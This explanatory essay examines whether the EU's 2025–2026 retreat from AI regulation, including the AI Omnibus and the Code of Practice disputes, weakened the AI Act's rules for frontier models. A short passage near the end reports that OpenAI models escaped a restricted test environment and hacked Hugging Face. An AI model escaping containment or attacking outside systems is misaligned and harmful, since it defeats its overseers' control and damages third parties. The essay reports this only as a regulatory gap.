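# Whether the EU's 2025 retreat from AI regulation weakened its frontier safety rules

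## The AI Act's separate rules for models and for high-risk uses

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It binds companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply from different dates. Most of its text covers particular uses of AI, such as sifting job applications or assessing travellers at a border. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are used in chatbots and many other products, and includes extra safety duties for companies that develop the most capable models.

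In 2025 EU leaders began to speak of AI in terms of competitiveness. In February the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. In November it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk uses, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made that proposal law in July 2026. The duties for general-purpose models, however, began on schedule on 2 August 2025. To judge whether the political shift reached the safety rules for the most capable models, one first needs to know which rules belong to which part of the Act.

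### Rules that depend on the use

In the Act, an "AI system" is an application that someone can use, such as a hiring tool, a chatbot, or the software in a medical scanner. The system's "provider" is the company that develops it and places it on the market under its own name. The provider's obligations depend on what the system is for.

Article 5 bans some uses of AI, including inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet.

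The AI Act allows high-risk uses under certain conditions. Article 6, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines two categories of high-risk AI. The first is AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or is itself such a product, where EU law already requires an outside body to check that product before sale. The second is AI for specific uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications, scoring a person's creditworthiness or weighing the evidence in an asylum claim. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because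 it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, control the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment. The legislators postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

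Article 50 sets lighter duties on disclosure. According to *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, providers of generative AI systems must mark their output in a machine-readable way, and organisations that use these systems must label deepfakes.

### Rules that attach to the model

A general-purpose model has no single use, so rules that depend on use cannot cover it. Article 3 defines such a model by its generality, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build it into many products. The European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply to the model itself, however it is used. In its answers on a later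 set of guidelines, the Commission adds that the rules for models cover a company outside Europe once it makes a model available in the EU, whether as a download, through a programming interface or inside an app.

Suppose one company trains a large language model and another builds a CV-screening tool on top of it. The developer of the model owes the model duties. The maker of the tool owes the high-risk duties, because recruitment is on the list. When the legislators gave toolmakers of this kind sixteen more months, the model developer's obligations did not move by a day. (A company that builds an application on its own model can owe both sets.)

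Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. On the European Commission's *Article 53* page it comes to four duties:

- Providers must keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it and how it scored, and hand this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
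- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the opt-outs that rights holders declare.
- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) publicly available. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

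Little in Article 53 concerns large-scale harm. Article 55 addresses it, but only for models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to everything that others build on those models. The impact may result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For example, according to the European Commission, a model might make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, or might act autonomously in ways that its developers fail to control.

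Providers of these models owe everything in Article 53 and four things more:

- **Evaluation.** They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and keeping a record of it.
- **Assessment and mitigation.** They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
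- **Incident reporting.** They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
- **Cybersecurity.** They must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

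These four points take up about 120 words in English, while Article 9, which covers only risk management for high-risk systems, has ten paragraphs. CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, found the Act relatively vague on how providers should carry out their duties, and singled out the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks as unclear in practice. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or who decides that a risk is acceptable. The working answers come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with a chapter on safety and security. Article 55 and that chapter together make up the EU's rules for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The frontier rules could therefore weaken without any amendment to the Act.

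### What the threshold of 10^25 measures

Article 51 sets out which models carry systemic risk. According to the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. Capability is hard to measure and easy to dispute, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

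A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The threshold is 10^25 of these operations, counted over the whole of training. Readers can easily mistake this total for a speed, because chip makers rate their products in operations per second. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand of them together would need less than twelve days. In March 2025 the European Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, citing the research group Epoch AI, and counted only a handful of companies with models trained on that scale. In July 2025 CSET gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples.

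Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in ability, because some algorithms use it better than others. The amount therefore does not measure what a model can do, still less how dangerous it is. Its advantage is that providers can tell early whether a model will pass the threshold, since they have to reserve computing capacity well before a large training run. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will.

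A provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its evaluation results, number of users and access to tools. It can also change the threshold by delegated act, which it drafts alone and Parliament or the Council can block. Raising the threshold would shrink the class without attracting much attention. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

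### Who enforces what

Under Article 88 the Commission alone supervises and enforces the chapter on models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. Article 3 defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to it in the Act as a reference to the Commission, so it is not an independent agency. The sole enforcer of the frontier rules is therefore also the institution that proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

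National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law, supervise most high-risk uses. The main exception is applications that companies build on their own models. The original Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising these. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus, makes that role exclusive and extends it to AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several fields, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. In this respect the Omnibus moved power towards Brussels, which complicates any account of it as simple deregulation.

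### The original calendar

The dates are in Articles 111 and 113. Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the general date of application, with some exceptions. The chapter on models applies earlier, from 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to investigate model providers start on the general date because they are in a different chapter, which has no exception. The article on fines also starts then, because Article 113 expressly excludes it from early application. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, gives the same dates and describes the year between them as a grace period for providers to work with the AI Office.

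| Date in the original Act | What begins | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act is in force, though its duties do not yet apply | Article 113 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses | Article 113(a) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over model providers, including fines | Article 113, general date |
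| 2 August 2026 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III (since postponed) | Article 113, general date |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (since postponed) | Article 113(c), original wording |

For one year, the duties bound providers but the Commission could not enforce them. A company that released a new frontier model in the autumn of 2025 without assessing its risks would have broken the law, but the Commission could not have fined it that autumn. Older models, including the four that CSET named, have until August 2027 to comply. Both delays were in the Act from the start, so neither is evidence of a retreat in 2025.

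### What signing a code of practice does

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, voluntary documents that explain how providers can comply with Articles 53 and 55. Companies, national authorities, independent experts and civil society groups can take part in the drafting. The deadline for the codes was 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties in those articles began.

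Until there is a European harmonised standard, a technical specification from one of the EU's recognised standards bodies, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. This is weaker than a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) reserve that presumption for companies that follow a harmonised standard. CSET was mistaken in writing that the Code offers it too. Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity.

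In a dispute, a company with a presumption in its favour could point to the standard, and the authority would have to show what is wrong. A signatory of the Code could offer its conduct under the Code as evidence, but the Commission could still find that evidence insufficient.

The benefits of signing are mostly practical. A signatory has a ready-made way to comply, and the AI Office can monitor it by checking whether it keeps its commitments. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take those commitments into account when setting any fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. This applies to Meta, which had announced by July 2025 that it would not sign.

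Under the 2024 Act, the Commission could give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under the scrutiny of the member states. The Commission explained in March 2025 that even this approval would not give signatories a presumption of conformity. The AI Omnibus deleted the power, on the reasoning that documents with so little legal effect do not need formal approval. Providers can now rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Article 56(9) still allows the Commission to go further if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. It may then write its own common rules for Articles 53 and 55, which would bind every provider those articles cover.

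The EU could have weakened its frontier rules through the wording of Article 55, the threshold in Article 51, the contents of the Code, or the Commission's willingness and capacity to enforce them. The high-risk duties it postponed are in a different part of the law.

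## Three readings of what happened in 2025

Everyone in this debate accepts that the high-risk duties and the frontier duties are in different parts of the Act. They disagree about how much that protects the frontier duties. The European Commission and several law firms point out that the safety duties for the most capable models began on time and that the amendments dealt with other matters. Some researchers and digital-rights groups argue that lawmakers gave companies reason to doubt the rest of the Act by reopening it before most of it applied. Technology companies, along with some economists and legal scholars, think the rules were too heavy from the start and that the EU relaxed them too little.

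Some of these people wrote before the model duties began and others after the AI Omnibus had passed, and most of them had the whole Act in mind. An argument about hiring software does not necessarily apply to frontier models, so it matters which duties each argument is about.

### The case that the frontier duties survived

In the explanatory memorandum to the AI Omnibus, which it proposed on 19 November 2025, the European Commission wrote that the duties for general-purpose models were "already applicable". The problem was with the high-risk duties, because member states were late in naming the authorities that would supervise them and the bodies that would run conformity assessments, and the harmonised standards did not exist yet. The Commission therefore proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards or other guidance. It called its amendments "technical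 in nature" and expected them not to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the Act would still cover the same systems and require the same things of them.

This argument has three premises: the frontier duties began on the date the Act had set, the amendments changed the timing of other duties, and that timing changed because of a shortage of standards, which the frontier duties did not depend on. If all three are true, the delay is not evidence that the EU became more lenient toward frontier models.

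The argument depends mostly on the premise about standards. A company with a high-risk system has to meet broad legal requirements, on data quality for example, and a standard turns them into something an engineer can check. Without one, each company has to guess what its national authority will accept. *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as saying that the standards had to be ready a year before the requirements took effect. Frontier developers had the Code of Practice as a substitute. Standards bodies can take years, as *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains, so the AI Office organised independent experts to write the Code, which took them eleven months.

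The Commission also held firm on the model duties when it had an excuse to delay them. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), the spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out stopping the clock, granting a grace period or pausing the duties. The Code was then two months late, the duties were less than a month away, and industry was already complaining that late guidance left companies too little time. Makers of high-risk systems later won a delay of up to sixteen months with the same complaint, but the Commission let the model duties begin on time.

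Several law firms accepted the Commission's account. In November 2025, Lewis Silkin considered whether the EU's influence over other countries' rules was giving way to a "Washington effect", and decided that the proposal looked more like "calibration, not capitulation". It argued that heavy enforcement was never going to start immediately, because standards and guidance were unfinished and national authorities still had to hire. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, large fines had also come only after long investigations. On this view, postponing rules that nobody was ready to enforce does little harm. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the aim as "practical optimisation" that does not reopen the Act's political compromises, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says the proposal changes timing and procedure but not the substantive obligations.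 In October 2026, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU still insisted that the Act was powerful enough, because it forces companies to assess and mitigate risks and backs this with fines and even bans.

This case is strong on the legal text but weaker as an account of how firm the Commission's commitments are. In July, Regnier listed the high-risk duties due in August 2026 among the legal deadlines about which there was "very little we can do". Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed to move them. A deadline in EU law binds the Commission only until the legislators change it, and the Commission proposes the changes. Regnier also told reporters that the date from which signatories would have to honour the Code was open to discussion. The Commission justified skipping an impact assessment by describing the amendments as technical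 and saying there were no policy options worth comparing, but keeping the original dates was surely one such option.

The Commission and the law firms can therefore show that the frontier duties remained in the law throughout 2025, but not that being in the law makes a duty safe.

### The case that companies learned to wait

*The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) made the political argument in May 2025, before the model duties began and six months before the Omnibus. Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, saw a "deregulatory turn". Less than a year earlier, the EU had presented the newly adopted AI Act as proof of its power to regulate, and had promised codes of practice, technical standards and a liability directive to accompany it. By May the Commission had shelved the directive, which she treats as the best example of the turn. Enforcement of the Digital Services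 Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was uncertain. The new AI codes, she wrote, "focus more on help and support than on firm restraints". She feared that the EU would dismantle its rules "before they have had a chance to deliver meaningful success".

Csernatoni thinks the retreat mainly damages the EU's credibility. EU rules often shape what companies and governments do outside Europe, an influence known as the Brussels effect, and she expects it to shrink if the EU backs away from its own laws. She also doubts that Europe gains much in return, because looser rules would not fix its shortage of venture capital or its reliance on American cloud providers. AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital in 2023, against $68 billion in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds 2%.

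Csernatoni sees some continuity between 2025 and earlier years. She writes that lobbying by companies and member states had already won exceptions in the Act itself, including one that leaves national-security uses outside its scope. This makes it harder to say exactly what changed in 2025.

EDRi, a network of European digital-rights organisations, added an argument about precedent after the EU institutions settled the final terms of the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. In *AI Omnibus deal*, it urged Parliament and the Council to reject the agreement. It warned that if the EU reopens new laws before they apply, "powerful actors can treat implementation as a second chance to weaken rules ...". EDRi also objected to the rushed process, thin evidence and missing impact assessment. These objections bear on precedent too, because a law that legislators can reopen quickly and with little justification is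 easy to reopen again.

With its unstated assumptions filled in, the argument runs:

1. A duty changes what a company does only as far as the company expects someone to enforce it.
2. Companies form that expectation by watching what lawmakers and regulators have done before.
3. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties before they had applied for a single day, after companies had lobbied for a delay.
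4. Companies therefore have reason to treat the Act's other duties as negotiable, including the ones that the Omnibus left alone.

A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, and full compliance would cost it €30 million. On money alone, compliance pays once the company puts the chance of the maximum fine above 10%. If it also sees an even chance that legislators will postpone or soften the duty first, the break-even point doubles to 20%, even though the duty's wording is the same.

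EDRi's warning concerns laws that legislators reopen before they apply, but Article 55's duties for frontier models had already applied for three and a half months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Suspending a duty already in force is a bigger step than postponing a future one. However, the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, so developers deciding how much to spend on risk assessment faced no immediate penalty while the politics shifted.

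Frontier developers also had their own reasons to do much of what the Code requires. Prović points out that the required safety framework resembles policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, though the Code is more specific, for example in requiring companies to define risk thresholds in advance. If a company already does most of what the law requires, complying adds little cost, and expecting less enforcement changes its behavior less. The risk of noncompliance is greatest for the parts of the Code that companies would not otherwise follow, and for any company that decides its earlier policies committed it to too much.

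OpenAI and Mistral had committed to the Code by mid-July 2025, and most major developers followed. This is some evidence that developers did not generally decide to wait, but it is not conclusive, because signing takes little effort compared with years of testing and reporting.

Supporters of this view can also point out that the reopening may not be over. In November 2025, the Commission did not rule out further changes to the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies*. Michael O'Flaherty, human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, told Kroet that Europe should simplify where it could but not "give in to the very heavy tech lobby".

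### The case that the rules are still too heavy

CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected to the rules at each stage. Its statement *AI Act* (2025) appeared on 10 July, the day the Commission published the Code. In it, policy manager Boniface de Champris granted that the safety measures had become clearer but called them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", citing external evaluations, which are tests of a model by people outside the company that built it. He also argued that signatories were worse off than companies that didn't sign. If the Code requires more than the Act, a company that signs takes on work that its competitors can avoid.

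Eight days later Meta refused to sign the code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who objected that it created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported in July 2025 that nearly 50 chief executives had called in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for general-purpose models as well as high-risk ones. Kroet lists ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral among the signatories' companies. Mistral asked for the delay and committed to the Code in the same month. The Omnibus gave the companies part of what they wanted on high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

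When the Commission published its proposal, the industry association CCIA Europe welcomed the more realistic deadlines but regretted, in *Digital Omnibus* (2025), that the Commission had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. The complaint has some basis. According to Prović, the Code's drafters wanted its safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 companies at a time, while the threshold of 10^25 operations caught about 33 models in July 2025. One company can have several models above the threshold, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But Prović also calls the threshold a crude proxy that could extend the strictest duties well beyond frontier models.

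CCIA Europe set out a fuller list of demands in January 2026, in the eight recommendations of its *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The association asks for fixed dates for the high-risk duties, because under the proposal the Commission could have started some of them at six months' notice. It also wants a longer grace period for marking AI-generated content, a choice of assessors besides the Commission, and the simpler paperwork for small firms extended to companies of every size. Finally, it wants the law to make promoting innovation a central part of every regulator's job.

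The association's eight recommendations do not include changing Article 55 or the threshold in Article 51, even though it had called the threshold outdated two months earlier. Its demand for an innovation mandate could still matter for frontier models, because the mandate would cover EU regulators as well as national ones. If it were adopted, the AI Office would have to weigh innovation when judging, for example, whether a developer has tested a model enough.

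The best-known call for a pause came from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on Europe's economy had put competitiveness at the centre of EU politics. In his speech of 16 September 2025 (Draghi, 2025, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*), he asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. It would apply to "the next stage", which covers high-risk systems in areas like critical infrastructure and health, and last until "we better understand the drawbacks". Draghi called the AI Act a source of uncertainty, but said that its first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities.

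Draghi went further in the same speech, saying that enforcement should rest on "ex post assessment", which judges models by "their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". Article 55 largely does the opposite, requiring providers to reduce possible risks before anyone has been harmed. Tests of what a model can do would fit Draghi's principle, but a duty to guard against a catastrophe that has never happened fits it badly. For biological weapons or loss of control, the frontier rules exist to avoid waiting until the risk has been demonstrated. Draghi did not say how far he would take the idea.

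Like critics in industry, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the retreat was too small. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a comment on the finished Omnibus, she calls its changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that Brussels gained time without repairing the Act. Unlike Meta and CCIA Europe, she directs her criticism at the high-risk rules, so one can agree with all of it without objecting to Article 55.

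The full argument is that the Act and the Code demand more than the risks justify, that Europe is already behind and cannot afford the cost, and that the Omnibus moved dates but left the demands in place, so the legislators should cut further. The best evidence that Europe is behind comes from Draghi, who said that in 2024 the United States produced 40 large foundation models, China 15 and the EU 3. The claim that the rules demand too much is harder to judge, because none of CCIA Europe's three texts gives a figure for what the safety duties cost a developer. The Commission estimated that the whole Omnibus would save between €297 million and €433 million, but that estimate mostly concerns other duties. Csernatoni cites similar figures for Europe's lag but blames it on scarce capital and fragmented markets.

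### What the opponents agree on

The opponents are closer on some points than their language suggests. Nobody denies that the standards were late. The Commission and CCIA Europe treat the delay as a reason for postponement, while EDRi thinks the Commission should have put its effort into finishing the standards and enforcing the law.

They also implicitly agree about what the Omnibus did to the frontier rules. CCIA Europe complained that it left the threshold unchanged. EDRi's list of damage named delayed high-risk duties, a thinner public database, weaker coverage of machinery and looser handling of sensitive data, but not Article 55. A trade association that wanted the frontier rules cut and a campaign group that feared cuts both reported none, so the legal text probably survived.

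Even the motive for the Omnibus is less disputed than one would expect. BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), a statement by the European employers' federation, described the package as an answer to "legitimate and long-standing demands" from business, and as "democratic responsiveness" rather than a surrender to outside pressure. EDRi agrees that companies got something they had asked for, but calls it lobbying. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of its amendments as technical.

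The widest agreement is on enforcement. Prović concludes that the Code will succeed only if the EU has the political will and capacity to enforce it. She works at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, and she leaves open whether the office has the expertise and will resist American pressure. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, took a similar position when the Code came out. He told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not honouring the Code, and that the Act's credibility now depended on oversight with real consequences.

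Industry's complaint that signatories are treated unfairly also depends on enforcement. Prović expects companies that refuse the Code to face closer scrutiny. If the Commission checks them rigorously, signing is the easier route. Otherwise, de Champris is right, and signatories have volunteered for obligations that others escape. Lewis Silkin's reassurance is also a reason for concern, because if serious enforcement always takes years to arrive, that holds for frontier developers too.

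### Where they part

Five questions remain in dispute, and the answers do not all favour the same side.

- Did the frontier duties lose content? Article 55 and the threshold are intact, so any loss has to be in the Code. Several members of Parliament alleged late cuts to its provisions on public transparency and risk assessment. CCIA Europe thought the same chapter too demanding, and Csernatoni had found the codes too soft while they were still in draft. Only a comparison of the drafts can sort this out, and it has to separate text that became shorter from duties that became weaker.

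- Does delay elsewhere matter for frontier safety? Directly it matters little, because the postponed duties mostly bind other companies for other reasons. The indirect effect runs through what model developers expect, and it would show in their behaviour: late or thin risk assessments, commitments that they quietly drop, or new demands for postponement. If they behave as they would have done anyway, EDRi's precedent is a problem for hiring software and border control more than for frontier models.

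- Was the liability proposal a real loss? Csernatoni thinks so, because the directive would have helped people after AI had harmed them, by easing the burden of proving exactly how a system caused the damage. Its critics thought that it overlapped with existing product liability and national law. Anyone who shares Draghi's preference for judging AI after the fact has some reason to regret its withdrawal, since liability law works after the fact.

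- Could the Commission enforce the frontier rules, and would it? It did not wait long to begin. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. By late November, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Yet Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from the Commission president's own party, complained that autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Requests for information can lead to corrections and fines, or to nothing.

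- Did the rules reach far enough to begin with? In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report that the breach fell into a murky area, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If that is right, the legislators could have kept every word of the frontier rules and still left a dangerous stage of a model's life poorly covered. The gap would then date from 2024, when they adopted the Act.

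## What EU leaders said in 2025 and the pressure they were under

The wording of Article 55 did not change in 2025. If the political retreat affected frontier developers that year, it probably did so through what officials said and what companies concluded from it. Companies can learn more from some statements than from others. A change of emphasis, such as a speech that focuses on investment where an earlier one would have focused on risk, does not change any duty. A promise about future law means that officials intend to propose, withdraw or postpone legislation. A commitment on enforcement concerns duties that legislators have already adopted, and companies can learn from it whether those duties will start on time and how strictly the Commission will apply them.

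### Two speeches in Paris

On 10 and 11 February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international meetings that began with a focus on AI safety. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that the earlier summits had done the groundwork on safety and that this one was about action. She talked mostly about money. A group of companies and investors called the EU AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, and she offered to add €50 billion, for a total of €200 billion. The total included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

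Birchard (2025) noted in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* that von der Leyen said the words "rules" and "regulations" only once. She used them to defend the AI Act, which she said gave 450 million people one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones. She then promised to cut red tape but did not name a law or duty that she would cut, so for a frontier developer only the emphasis changed.

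The American vice-president spoke more bluntly, saying in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Vance, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He named two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, but not the AI Act. The United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration, which 60 nations had endorsed.

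The Commission decided to withdraw the AI Liability Directive the same day. On 14 February Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, denied in a Financial Times interview that American pressure was the reason. She said the EU wanted to become more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, as Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* recounts. In the same interview she said the Code of Practice would limit reporting requirements to those already in the AI rules. This promise about the content of the frontier rules, made while independent experts were still drafting the Code, mattered more to frontier developers than either speech in Paris.

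Carla Hustedt of Germany's Mercator Foundation told Birchard that she feared the "anti-regulation narrative" would lead Europe to stop taking implementation seriously. At that point, nobody in the Commission had proposed to delay any part of the Act.

### The Action Plan and the American letter

On 9 April the European Commission published its plan for catching up in AI, the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). MLex's *Action plan to make Europe an ‘AI continent’ published by EU Commission* (2025) lists its five parts as regulatory simplification, computing infrastructure, data, skills and industrial application. The plan proposed modest measures on the AI Act, including a service desk to answer companies' questions and a public consultation on how to make compliance easier. MLex thought the consultation might inform amendments, but the law firm Bird & Bird noted in its commentary, *AI Continent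 Plan*, that the Commission had not indicated that it would amend the Act.

Bird & Bird also saw a possible conflict over general-purpose models, because the Commission would be advising companies through the service desk while also supervising them. This need not weaken supervision, since regulators often publish guidance, but a company that has followed the desk's advice will be harder to fine.

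In the same month, the US government objected to the frontier rules themselves. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported on 25 April that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments. The mission objected to the latest draft of the Code and said the EU should not adopt it in that form. According to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the mission called the draft excessively burdensome and asked the EU to stop implementing the whole Act until it had addressed the American concerns. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, confirmed that it had received the letter. The request to stop implementation is less certain, because the letter is not public and Bloomberg got this detail from one unnamed person.

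Virkkunen said in an April interview with European newspapers, including The Guardian, that the EU would not compromise on its digital rules to get a trade deal with Donald Trump. Her statement covered all of those rules, including the duties for AI models, which she did not single out.

An official in the AI Office told Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, that American companies' attitude to the Code had not changed with the new administration. The official also said the 2 May deadline was missed because participants had asked for more time to comment. Meta's head of global affairs had already said in February that the company would not sign the Code as it then stood.

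### The pause that the Commission considered and refused

On 26 May Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application*, reported that the Commission was considering a postponement because of the controversy over the Code, growing resistance from industry, and late technical standards. His report concerned the Act's application in general, and the model duties were due to apply in less than ten weeks. The EU had set a precedent in April, when it "stopped the clock" on two laws about companies' sustainability with a short directive that changed their dates. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, say it later emerged that the Commission had considered a pause only if there were problems with the standards. If so, the model duties were always unlikely to be delayed, but companies could not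 have known that in May.

Some national governments also pushed for a delay. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) mentions a reported proposal from Poland, which then chaired the Council, to delay the Act's dates of application. FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause* notes that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had publicly called for a freeze. When ministers met on 5 June, the Czech deputy minister asked for a two-year delay to every part of the Act not yet in place, which would have included Article 55. Spain's minister supported simplification but said the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them.

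Virkkunen told the same meeting that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". She didn't say which parts. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that she also said the discussion had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. This comment from the commissioner responsible gives some support to the argument that talk of delay weakens rules before anyone changes them, but she named no companies and may have had the high-risk rules in mind. Kai Zenner, who runs Axel Voss's office in Parliament, told Andrews the Commission was "heavily divided", with officials telling journalists different things.

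Two open letters followed within a week. On 30 June, Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) published a letter in which more than 30 founders and investors asked for a pause in the Act's rollout. On 3 July, the chief executives' letter asked for a two-year pause of both the high-risk and the model duties. It appeared on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group whose €150 billion von der Leyen had welcomed in Paris. Mistral and a few other AI companies signed it, but most signatories were companies in other industries, such as Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Carrefour and the insurer Axa. No American frontier developer signed. Campaigners and academics replied with EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which opposed any delay.

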